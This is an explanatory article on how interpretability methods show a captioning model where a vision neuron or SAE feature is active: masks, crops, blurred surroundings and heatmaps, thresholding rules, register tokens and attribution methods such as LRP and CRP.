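# Showing a captioner where a vision neuron is active: masks, crops, blurred surroundings and heatmaps

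## What a captioner is shown when it describes a neuron

Neuron description is a task in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A vision model passes an image through many layers of small components called neurons, some of which react to things a person can name, such as dog noses, plaid shirts or anything red. Researchers want a short plain-English phrase for each one. A model can have thousands of neurons, so people rarely write the phrases by hand. The usual automatic method collects the images that make a neuron react most strongly, marks where in each image the reaction occurs, and passes the marked images to a captioning model.

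Captions need to be accurate because they have practical uses. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random, mostly wrong names. They searched the captions of the classifier's neurons for the words "text", "word" and "letter" and deleted 13 of the neurons they found. Accuracy on the misleading pictures rose by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%. The search would have missed those neurons if their captions had named whatever was next to the printed words.

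### Units and their activation maps

A *unit* is the single component the captioner describes, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. What counts as one unit depends on the model.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter performs the same calculation at every location, producing a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern is present and low elsewhere. This grid is called a channel. Each channel is one unit, and its values form the unit's *activation map*. The map is usually coarser than the image because the network shrinks its grids from layer to layer. Much of the literature calls a channel a "neuron"; *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) both include a footnote about this.

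Many convolutional networks finish by averaging each grid of activations into one number, which discards the location. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a comparison of description methods, uses the averaged number to score descriptions but gives the grid from before the averaging to the methods that need a map.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch through all its layers. The units studied are usually neurons in the fully connected parts of each layer, which process every token separately. Each neuron therefore has one activation per patch, and arranging these values in the patches' original positions gives an activation map much like the convolutional one. But tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention, so a patch's high value may be caused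 by something elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, warn that an active patch often appears alongside the cause of the activation rather than being the cause itself. Many vision transformers also have an extra "class token", which gathers information about the whole image and has no place in the grid, so a unit that works on it has an activation but no map. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) recovers a location for such units indirectly, using gradients to trace which patch-level units support them.

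Many neurons are hard to caption because they react to several unrelated things. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2024) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. No short caption will fit such a neuron well. One leading explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over several neurons.

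A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an additional network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the model's list of numbers for one token, z, and computes a much longer list

f(z) = TopK(zW + b)

where W and b are learned weights and TopK sets everything except the K largest entries to zero. It then rebuilds the original as f(z)V + c, with V and c also learned. Since only a few entries of f(z) survive, the SAE has to rebuild each token from a few rows of V, and training pushes those rows towards patterns that recur across many images. Each row is a *feature*, and the matching entry of f(z) is the feature's activation. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features; Zhang and colleagues trained one with about 131,000, of which at most 256 are active on any token.

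SAE features are units too. Like transformer neurons, they have maps because they are computed separately for each patch token. The map's resolution depends on the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues work with 576 patches per image (24 by 24). Ferrando and colleagues study two image encoders. The one in Google's Gemma 3 turns an image 896 pixels wide into 4,096 tokens (64 by 64), while the one in InternVL3 turns an image 448 pixels wide into 256 (16 by 16).

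### Exemplars and the captioner

An *exemplar* is an image that researchers show to the captioner because it activates the unit strongly. To find exemplars, they run a large collection of images through the model, reduce each activation map to a single score, commonly its mean, and keep the few images that score highest. Hernandez and colleagues use 15 per unit, and Zhang and colleagues pick 5 out of 46,684. With so few images, a coincidence such as the same animal appearing in all five looks just like a property of the unit.

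The *captioner* is the model that takes the exemplars and writes the description. Some captioners are trained for this task. For their description system, MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues showed people images with the active regions highlighted, collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 units, and trained a captioning model to imitate them. Other captioners are general-purpose models. Bai and colleagues use BLIP, an image captioner, to describe each exemplar separately, then ask GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that does not receive the images, what the captions have in common. Zhang and colleagues give the exemplars to LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a large vision-language model, and ask it for the common pattern. If it finds none, it is supposed to reply that it cannot produce an explanation.

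In all of these set-ups, the captioner receives only pictures and has no access to the neuron itself. If nothing in the pictures marks the active region, the caption can only be a guess based on the whole scene.

### The bird and the branch

Suppose a unit is active on branches, and its exemplars happen to be photographs of birds sitting on branches. Anyone asked what the photographs share would probably name the bird first, because it is centered, in focus and the subject of the picture. "Bird" fits every photograph, and a captioner that sees only the photographs can't tell that the activation map lies along the branch.

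Ferrando and colleagues found an SAE feature whose exemplar-based caption was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." They also described the feature using a second method, which they call steering. They gave the vision model a blank white image, added the feature's row of V to the model's internal state at every position, and asked the attached language model what it could see. It described a dense cluster of thin branches with small dark berries, and no bird. The steering description could be wrong, since steering did worse than the exemplar-based method on most of their measures, and they found cases like this one by looking through the features on which the two methods differed most. Even so, it is very natural to read the two captions as describing a branch feature whose exemplars are full of birds.

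Ferrando and colleagues use the term *contextual bias* for describing something that often appears alongside the active region instead of what is in it. The bias occurred in their experiments even though the exemplars had the active region marked with a mask or a heatmap, and how often it occurred depended heavily on which of the two they used.

The way the active region appears to the captioner is the *display*. There are four main families, and the bird photograph will do for all of them:

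- A mask covers everything outside the active region, typically in black, so that the captioner gets an irregular strip of twig and blossom and nothing else.
- A crop cuts out a rectangle around the region and throws the rest away, which lets the branch fill the frame but may bring the bird's feet along with it.
- Blurred surroundings, or an outline drawn around the region, keep the whole photograph and single out the branch as the one sharp or circled thing in it.
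- A heatmap overlay colours, brightens or fades the whole photograph according to the strength of the activation, so that the branch glows and the bird is still in plain view.

Each of these methods involves a choice about how much of the surroundings to hide. Hiding the bird removes the distraction, but hiding everything around the branch also makes the branch harder to recognise, because the bird gives the scale and the leaves and sky suggest a tree. A thin brown diagonal on a black background could also be a rope or a crack in a wall. A captioner that is shown only the diagonal may describe it as "brown lines", which is a different error, unless the unit really does react to brown lines, in which case it is the better caption.

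The problem is worse for units whose activity depends partly on the surroundings. Hernandez and colleagues describe one that is active on patches of grass near animals but inactive on grass with no animals nearby. If a captioner sees only the active region, the best possible caption is "grass", which leaves out the condition that animals are nearby. Showing it the whole scene may produce a caption about cows instead. A researcher can't tell from the activation map alone whether the surroundings matter, because the active region lies beside an animal for both the grass unit and the branch unit.

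Bai and colleagues raise much the same complaint about FALCON, a 2023 method that relies on crops of the most active regions to filter out unrelated concepts. They argue that cropping largely confines FALCON to local concepts and overlooks ones that belong to the image as a whole. Their own method adds crops to the pool of candidate images and keeps the uncropped originals too. This avoids choosing between crops and full images, but some of the images the captioner receives still contain the distraction.

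### From matching labels to writing captions

The first automatic method used no captioner. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They thresholded each unit's activation map to get a region, then named the unit after the concept whose labelled segments best overlapped that region. The method relied on location, but it could only give names that were already on the list. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) loosened the vocabulary but dropped the location. It averages the map to one number per image and uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together, to find the word whose scores across whole images best match the unit's activations. Such a method can separate the branch from the bird only if the collection has enough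 branches without birds. MILAN, in the same year, kept the location and replaced the list with free text by giving masked exemplars to its specially trained captioner. By 2024 general models had begun to replace such captioners, in the work of Bai and of Zhang and in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MAIA, an agent built around OpenAI's GPT-4V. Masked exemplars are one of several tools MAIA can use. It can also generate or edit images to test a guess, such as whether the unit still reacts once the bird is gone. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts from exemplars and experiments of this kind.

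Changing the display is easier with a general captioner than with MILAN's, which was trained on one way of highlighting regions and would probably have needed retraining for another. A general vision-language model accepts a photograph that is masked, cropped or overlaid with colour, and the researcher only has to explain the marking in the prompt. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) directly compares two displays. Its pipeline describes each feature from up to five top samples, once as they are and once with heatmaps laid over the images.

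## Turning an activation map into a region of the image

A mask, crop or outline needs a region with a definite edge, which an activation map doesn't have. Researchers therefore stretch the map to the size of the image, choose a cut-off, keep the places where the activation is above the cut-off, and sometimes tidy up the resulting pieces. The result is a yes-or-no map called the *activation mask*. A heatmap overlay can skip the cut-off and show the activation values directly. Two reasonable cut-offs can give regions that differ in area by a factor of nine.

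A single small example can illustrate all the rules: an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a convolutional unit whose activation map on that image is 7 by 7. Of the map's 49 cells, 40 have an activation of 0, five have 2, three have 6 and one has 10. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 of the image's 50,176 pixels.

### Enlarging the map

*Nearest-neighbour* upsampling gives each pixel the value of the closest cell, so the example map becomes a mosaic of 49 flat squares. *Bilinear* upsampling treats each cell's value as belonging to a single point and blends the values of the four nearest points. For a pixel that lies a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down between the values a and b (above) and c and d (below), the blended value is

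(1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + (1 − u)vc + uvd

Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation in Network Dissection, placing each cell's value at the centre of its *receptive field*, the part of the input image that can influence that cell. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does much the same for neurons in the language-model half of a vision-language model, scaling the grid of patch activations bilinearly to the size of the image. Ferrando and colleagues cover or show whole patches, which is equivalent to nearest-neighbour interpolation.

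Bilinear maps look better, but their smooth outlines contain no more information than the original grid. The blending can also shrink a region sharply. Suppose that the cell with value 10 is surrounded by zeros and the cut-off is 8. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, the whole square of 1,024 pixels passes. With bilinear upsampling, fewer than 90 pixels pass, because the value falls steadily away from the centre of the cell.

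The order of thresholding and upsampling can matter too. *Visual explanation of black-box model* (2021), which builds heatmaps to explain a classifier's decisions, thresholds the small map first and then enlarges the binary result. The order makes no difference with nearest-neighbour upsampling. Bilinear upsampling, however, blends the zeros and ones into a soft edge, which then needs a second cut-off or a partly transparent mask. The figures for the example below all assume nearest-neighbour upsampling, so each cell is kept or removed whole.

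### Network Dissection's cut-off and its score

MILAN's activation masks, and many later ones, go back to Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues run every image in their labelled collection, called Broden, through the network and pool all the activations of a unit, from every location in every image. For unit k they then choose the cut-off T_k so that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

where a_k is an activation drawn from that pool. Only one activation in 200 is above the cut-off. They upsample the unit's map on image x, call the result S_k(x), and keep the pixels where

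S_k(x) ≥ T_k

These pixels make up the activation mask M_k(x). Each unit has its own cut-off, which is the same in every image. A unit whose activations often reach 100 will have a much higher cut-off than one whose activations never pass 5. If the unit in the example has a cut-off of 8, only the cell with a value of 10 is kept, and the region covers 2.0% of the image.

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper on the same method, describes the cut-off slightly differently, as one that selects 0.5% of the pixels over the whole dataset. The two versions can give different cut-offs for a unit with small, sharp peaks, because bilinear upsampling shrinks the peaks and leaves fewer than 0.5% of pixels above a cut-off taken from the original grid.

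Bau and colleagues treat the mask as the unit's attempt to segment the image, and they mark that attempt against the human labels for 1,197 concepts in turn. If L_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x that carry the label c, the score is the *intersection over union* (IoU)

IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where the bars count pixels. The top of the fraction is the area where mask and label coincide, and the bottom is the area that at least one of them covers. A score of 1 would mean that the unit is above its cut-off on exactly the labelled pixels and nowhere else. Broden combines several older collections, and some kinds of label, such as textures, exist for only some of the images. The sums therefore run only over images that have at least one label of the same category as c, so that a stripe unit loses nothing for stripes that nobody was asked to label.

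Both sums run over all the images before the division, which makes a large difference to the score. Suppose the mask and the label cover the same 100 pixels in one image, while in another the label covers 900 pixels and the mask is empty. The pooled score is 100/1,000, or 0.1, whereas the average of the two separate scores, 1 and 0, is 0.5. Pooling counts every pixel of a large object that the unit fails to react to against the unit's score. Ferrando and colleagues judge a caption by computing IoU for each image and averaging the results, using only the images that activate the feature most. Their score leaves out images in which the captioned thing is present but the feature is inactive, so it isn't comparable with Network Dissection's.

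A unit counts as a detector of a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, the unit is named after the highest-scoring one. This threshold is very low by the standards of ordinary image segmentation. Even the ten ResNet units showcased at the top of Bau and colleagues' project page, with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train", score only between 0.087 and 0.293. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran Network Dissection on the last layer of a ResNet-18 and got an average IoU of 0.05. Nothing in the method makes 0.04 the right threshold. Bau and colleagues report that raising or lowering it changes the number of detectors in each network but leaves the order of the networks stable.

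The activation cut-off partly explains these low scores. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't overlap much with anything large. Broden has a colour name for every pixel, so the colour scores cover the entire collection. If a colour fills an eighth of those pixels, its score can be at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if every pixel in the mask has that colour. A unit could therefore detect the most vivid patches of blue perfectly and still score too low to qualify as a blue detector.

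Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The test covered the units of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak first-layer result to the label set, which has too few colours and textures to describe early units well.

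### Other ways to choose the cut-off

MILAN keeps the per-unit rule but uses a lower threshold. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* sets it at the 0.99 percentile of the neuron's activations, so the top 1% passes, twice Network Dissection's share. (The "0.99 percentile" here means the 99th percentile, and Network Dissection's "top 0.005 quantile" means the 99.5th.) MILAN formally defines a convolutional neuron's exemplars as all possible image patches, of the size of the receptive field, on which the activation exceeds this threshold. Nobody can list that set, so in practice MILAN uses the 15 masked images instead.

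A percentile can also come from a single image. Pan and colleagues upsample the activations for each image and keep the values above the 95th percentile, so the mask covers about 5% of the picture. A unit active along a whole branch therefore gets a region of the same area as a unit active on one berry. The exception is a map with fewer than 5% of its pixels above zero, where the percentile is zero and only the non-zero pixels pass. In the 49-cell example, the 95th percentile is 6, a value three cells share. Keeping only values above 6 leaves one cell, and including the ties leaves four. Bilinear upsampling removes most of the ties, and the rule then keeps roughly 2,500 pixels, the area of two and a half cells.

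The same percentage can describe a very different rule. If one pools a unit's activations over the whole dataset, the 95th percentile becomes a per-unit cut-off that lets through ten times as much as Network Dissection's. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the 0.95 percentile of the activation maps as the level for MAIA's masks, which could mean either rule. Reproducing a mask requires knowing both the percentile and the set of activations it was computed over.

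Bai and colleagues let each activation map set its own cut-off using Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979 for separating the dark and light parts of grey-scale images. The method tries every possible cut-off λ, splits the values into a background below it and a foreground above it, and computes the *between-class variance*

σ²(λ) = W_b W_f (μ_b − μ_f)²

Here W_b and W_f are the fractions of the map in the background and the foreground, and μ_b and μ_f are the average activations in each. The method picks the λ with the largest variance. The squared term is large when the two groups have very different averages, and the product W_b W_f is large when neither group is tiny, so the winning cut-off is a compromise between the two. The example map has four distinct values and so can split in three places:

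| Cut-off between | Cells kept | W_b | W_f | μ_b | μ_f | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 9 | 40/49 | 9/49 | 0 | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 45/49 | 4/49 | 0.22 | 7 | 3.44 |
| 6 and 10 | 1 | 48/49 | 1/49 | 0.58 | 10 | 1.77 |

Otsu's method sets the threshold between 2 and 6 and keeps four cells, 8.2% of the image. The last row has the widest gap between the averages, but the method doesn't select it because its foreground is a single cell.

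For SAE features, Ferrando and colleagues keep every patch where the activation is above zero. In the example, this keeps all nine non-zero cells, or 18.4% of the image, and more than half of that area has an activation of only 2. For an ordinary convolutional unit, this rule would be close to having no cut-off, but the SAE's TopK step has already set the weaker activations at each patch to zero. A non-zero value therefore means that the feature was stronger than nearly all the others at that patch. Unlike the per-unit rules, which compare a unit's activation with its own activations elsewhere, TopK compares different features at the same patch, so the effective threshold varies across the image. A weak activation can be kept on a plain stretch of sky, where few other features are strong, while a stronger one can be set to zero in a crowded part of the picture.

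### When nothing passes

A per-unit cut-off leaves most images with no region selected. With 7-by-7 maps, the top 0.5% of a unit's activations averages a quarter of a cell per image, so at least three in four images have no cell above the cut-off. This is useful information because it shows that the unit's activations in those images are not high relative to its activations across the dataset.

Rules that use one image at a time cannot show that a unit is only weakly active. Dividing every value in the example by ten leaves the unit barely active, but Otsu's method still keeps the same four cells and the non-zero rule keeps the same nine. The per-unit cut-off of 8 keeps none. A captioner given the fainter version with four cells marked would have no sign that the activation was weaker than usual.

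Even an image chosen as an exemplar for its strong activations can have an empty mask, because the usual score for choosing exemplars is the mean of the map, and a mean can be high without any peak. The example map has a mean of 0.78. An image with all 49 cells at 3 would rank far above it and still have an empty mask at a cut-off of 8. Someone then has to decide whether to drop that image, show it unmarked or lower the cut-off. The unit may be reacting to something spread across the whole scene, such as fog, in which case marking a small region would be a mistake.

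The per-unit rule requires the researcher to collect activations from many images before drawing the first mask, and the cut-off depends on which images are used. If half of them are of birds, a bird unit's top 0.5% will begin at a higher value than it would in a collection of street scenes, so the region on the same photograph will be smaller. Otsu's method and the non-zero rule use only the map itself and always give the same mask for the same map.

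### Cleaning up the pieces

The area that passes the cut-off may be in several pieces. Network Dissection keeps them all, which makes sense for comparing areas, since a picture of two dogs should give two regions. Bai and colleagues want a few separate regions to cut out, so they trace the outline of each piece with a standard image-processing library and put a bounding box around it. They then keep a fixed number of the largest boxes, skipping any that overlap too much with those already kept.

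Keeping only the largest piece can discard the place where the unit is most active. Suppose that in the example the three cells at 6 form a block and the cell at 10 stands alone on the other side of the image. Otsu's method keeps all four cells, but keeping only the largest piece then removes the cell at 10. Sorting the pieces by their highest activation would avoid this, but it could keep a speck and lose the object.

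### How the cut-off changes the label

Lowering the cut-off enlarges the region and can also change the kind of concept used to label the unit. La Rosa and colleagues tested this with *compositional explanations*, a version of Network Dissection that labels a unit with a short formula such as "street AND NOT building" instead of a single concept. They lowered the cut-off for 100 units in steps, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the range widened, colours became more common in the labels and objects became rarer.

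Some of the drift towards colours is probably a product of the scoring. La Rosa and colleagues reject the explanation that bigger masks favour bigger concepts, because colours and objects have similar average areas and still move in opposite directions. They conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. But the score adds up areas over the whole dataset, so the number of images matters as much as the area in each. In Broden an average colour label occurs in 59,250 images and an average object label in 491. The total area of a colour is therefore so large that only a large mask can score well against it.

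Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five bands, from lowest to highest, and found the best formula for each band separately. In a ResNet-18, the lowest band got a label like "black OR blue OR grey" for 93% of 128 randomly chosen units, and the second-lowest did for 37%. Such labels almost never appeared in the top three bands. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks, every band got labels of this sort. They call activations with these labels *unspecialised*. The search falls back on such formulas when there is no pattern to find.

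This counts against using the non-zero rule on an ordinary convolutional unit, since much of the region would come from activations that match nothing in particular. The rule may still work for SAE features, because the TopK step has already removed most of the weak values, but La Rosa and colleagues didn't test them.

Their observation about location matters more for captioning because it doesn't depend on the label set. In networks that set negative activations to zero, the highest band tended to cover an object, while the lower bands covered more general things around it, such as sky or buildings. Lowering the cut-off therefore extends the region from the object into its surroundings. If a unit is most active on a branch, a mask with a low cut-off could include a nearby bird that a higher cut-off would remove.

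A strict cut-off can also hide some of what a unit responds to. One unit had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands, and a mask drawn at the top would show only one of these. When La Rosa and colleagues checked the 128 units by hand, about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas, who introduced compositional explanations, had looked only at the top activations and found unrelated concepts in 31% of neurons. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. They also blanked out one band at a time to see whether the network's predictions changed. Removing the highest band changed 13.8% of them, and removing any one of the three middle bands changed between 11.6% and 12.9%, so the network was using activations that Network Dissection's cut-off would have excluded.

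## Checking that the active location drives the neuron

Every way of cutting a region out of an activation map assumes that the evidence for an activation lies where the activation is. In the 49-cell example, masking the image around the cell with a value of 10 would leave the captioner a 32-by-32-pixel square. But the unit computed the 10 from a much larger part of the image, possibly all of it. If the evidence lies outside the square, the captioner will describe the wrong thing, however carefully the researcher chose the cut-off.

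### The receptive field of a convolutional cell

In a convolutional network, one can calculate how far the evidence could be from the cell. Each layer widens the receptive field from r to

r + (k − 1)j

where k is the width of the layer's filter and j is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring cells of the grid it reads. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has thirteen convolutional layers with filters 3 cells wide and five pooling steps that each halve the grid and so double j. The first two convolutions give receptive fields of 3 and 5 pixels, and the first pooling step gives 6. By the final 7-by-7 map the receptive field is 212 pixels wide, while the cells are still only 32 pixels apart. For the middle cell, that is about 90% of a 224-pixel image and 44 times the area that a mask of the cell would show.

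In practice the mismatch is smaller, because pixels near the centre of the receptive field have far more influence than those at its edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve, and that the pixels with significant influence fill only a fraction of the full field. A convolutional unit's active cell is therefore usually in roughly the right place. The masked region is more likely to be too small, so it may show only a wing when the unit's activation depends on the whole bird.

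### Attention and register tokens

A patch token in a vision transformer has no such bias towards the centre. Attention makes its receptive field the whole image from the first layer on.

Some tokens largely stop describing their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, about 2% of patch tokens had a norm (the token's length as a vector) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers appeared mostly on plain background, in patches that closely resembled their neighbours. The researchers then trained simple linear models to make predictions from one token at a time. The models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% from an outlier. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 17.1% accuracy from an ordinary token and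 79.1% from an outlier. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network learns which patches contain little information and reuses their tokens to store facts about the whole image.

A unit that is active on such tokens may have its brightest patch in an empty corner of the sky, and a captioner shown that corner will write "clear blue sky". Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found such units in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active on the outliers, and their activation maps matched the outlier positions almost exactly. When Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set its other activations to zero, the outliers moved to that patch. They could even arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. Setting these neurons to zero everywhere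 lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by about 20%, so the neurons matter to the model even though a caption of their brightest patches would miss what they do.

Darcet and colleagues remove the outliers from the image by training the model with a few extra tokens, called *registers*, that belong to no patch. Jiang and colleagues get a similar result without retraining by adding one empty token and moving the activations there. Their search procedure averages each neuron's activation over the outlier positions in many images. A researcher who only wants captions could also use this procedure to find the neurons with the highest averages and set them aside before captioning.

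Not every model needs this. Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) also found none in DINOv2-small, but they did find them in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, a classifier trained with labels. They warn against looking for outliers in attention maps, since a patch can receive a lot of attention without having an unusual norm.

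That makes a recent result hard to interpret. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on outlier tokens and had Gemma 3 caption the nine most active patches of each feature. The captions mostly described background and texture, and they propose that outliers serve as a "texture sink". But a captioner shown patches of plain background would write similar captions whatever the tokens held. They checked the labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's space and found agreement. However, their model was DINOv2-small, and they defined outliers as the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, a rule that selects the same share whether or not any token is abnormal. Removing the five most active outlier features lowered the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by only 0.31%, as might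 also happen with ordinary background tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the last layer and Varma and colleagues at layer 8, so there may have been real outliers in between. Either way, the captions are weak evidence about what outliers hold in larger models.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

An attribution map shows how much each pixel or patch contributed to an activation, including those outside the active location. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradients tend to be noisy in deep networks, so the map is often a scatter of dots.

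*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the activation among the inputs instead, one layer at a time. Suppose input i has the value a_i and is connected to neuron j by the weight w_ij. Its contribution is z_ij = a_i w_ij, and the contributions of all the inputs add up to z_j. If neuron j has been given relevance R_j, input i receives

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

and its own relevance R_i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

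A unit with an activation of 10 might read two neurons, A and B. A has the value 3, with 1 from pixel p and 2 from pixel q. B has the value 4, with 3 from q and 1 from pixel r. The unit gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, so 6 of its 10 comes from A and 4 from B. Going backwards, A passes its 6 to p and q in the ratio 1 to 2, so they get 2 and 4. B passes its 4 to q and r in the ratio 3 to 1, so they get 3 and 1. The totals are 2 for p, 7 for q and 1 for r, which add up to 10 again. Pixel q contributed most because it fed both neurons.

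The basic formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and the inputs receive 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. LRP therefore has several variant rules. One adds a small number to the denominator, and another counts only the positive contributions. A third, the flat rule, divides the relevance equally among all the inputs, regardless of their values and weights. Researchers usually use different rules for different layers.

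LRP was designed to explain a model's final output, such as the score for "dog". Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted it to single units. *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP) adds a switch to the formula:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_jc · R_j

In the chosen layer, δ_jc is 1 if neuron j belongs to the selected channel c and 0 otherwise, so only relevance that passes through that channel reaches the pixels. The other layers don't use δ_jc, and relevance flows through them as usual.

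If the backward pass starts at the class score, the map shows where the model used the channel to recognise that class. If it starts at the channel itself, with each location's activation as its initial relevance, the map shows what made the channel active, regardless of how the model used it later. Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel in a bird classifier that is strongly active on green but that the classifier uses to detect yellow. On a bird with both colours, the relevance for the class peaks on a yellow patch. For a caption of what activates a unit, the backward pass should therefore start at the channel.

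To display exemplars, Achtibat and colleagues crop each image to the receptive field of the most active location, which they can find by running LRP with the flat rule alone and keeping every pixel that receives any relevance. They then compute the CRP map inside the crop, smooth it, and black out everything below 40% of the map's maximum. The exemplars for one channel included a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a drill throwing off a blue spark, but the attribution fell on the stripes of the bird's breast and on the hair-like sparks to the right of the drill. Achtibat and colleagues say in a footnote that the spot and the spark had distracted them too.

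### SemanticLens's crop

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CRP to prepare exemplars for every unit in a model. SemanticLens passes the exemplars to a model such as CLIP, which turns each one into a list of numbers, and averages each unit's lists so that people can search for units by typing a word. Any background left in the exemplars also goes into that average.

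The region comes from a CRP map for the unit's most active location. Dreyer and colleagues smooth the map with a Gaussian blur 51 pixels wide and crop the image to the rectangle that contains every value above 1% of the maximum. In the pictures they show to people, they also darken everything below 2% with a partly transparent black mask. They give CLIP the unmasked crop because masked images may be unlike anything in its training data.

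A 1% cut-off is much more lenient than the 40% that Achtibat and colleagues use. It removes only the parts of the image that contributed almost nothing, so a bird that slightly helped activate a branch unit would stay in the crop. The blur keeps a single stray pixel from stretching the rectangle across the whole image, but it also spreads every small region outwards.

Dreyer and colleagues had no version of CRP for vision transformers, so they used the enlarged activation map in place of an attribution map. The method therefore relies on the active location in the models where attention and outlier tokens make that location least reliable.

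### When the active patches are not the cause

Han and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong for SAE features. They trained an SAE on each layer of a CLIP vision transformer, using 500 million image patches per layer. For each feature, they attributed its activation at a highly active patch to the patches of the input image, mainly with AttnLRP, which extends LRP to attention layers. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field, although it describes one feature on one image rather than a general property of the network.

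For each layer, they then looked through the first 100 features and counted those whose most active patches were in a different place from the patches identified by attribution. Such features were rare before layer 9, and all of those early ones were active only on the class token. They became much more common in later layers, peaking at about 14% in layer 22. Many represented abstract or composite things, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

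Han and colleagues named one feature "Despair". It was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature turned out to be active only when there was also a frowning face. A captioner shown the floor could not have found this. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so they labelled it "roaring face". Here the active patch was relevant, but a caption based on it would have been too broad.

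The 14% is a rough figure. With 100 features, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 9% to 22%, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective. The first 100 features may also be atypical, because they came from a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that the earliest features can reconstruct the input without the later ones. This tends to make the early features more general. Still, even in the worst layer, the active patches and the attribution agreed for most of the features examined. For those features, a mask drawn from the activation map would have been in the right place.

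Han and colleagues also checked the attribution maps with an *insertion test*. They started from a blank image, added the original patches in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. Patches ranked by attribution restored it much faster than patches ranked by activation, and AttnLRP did better than the other attribution methods they tried. Attribution did modestly better than activation even for features whose activation was in the expected place.

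### What attribution costs

Activation maps take almost no extra compute, since one forward pass gives the maps of every unit on an image. Attribution by LRP or gradients requires a separate backward pass for each unit and exemplar, so an SAE with 8,192 features and 15 exemplars per feature would require 122,880 backward passes. KernelSHAP, one of the alternatives that Han and colleagues tested, doesn't use gradients but requires running the model many times with different patches hidden. LRP also requires rules for every type of layer, so SemanticLens could use it on convolutional networks but not on transformers.

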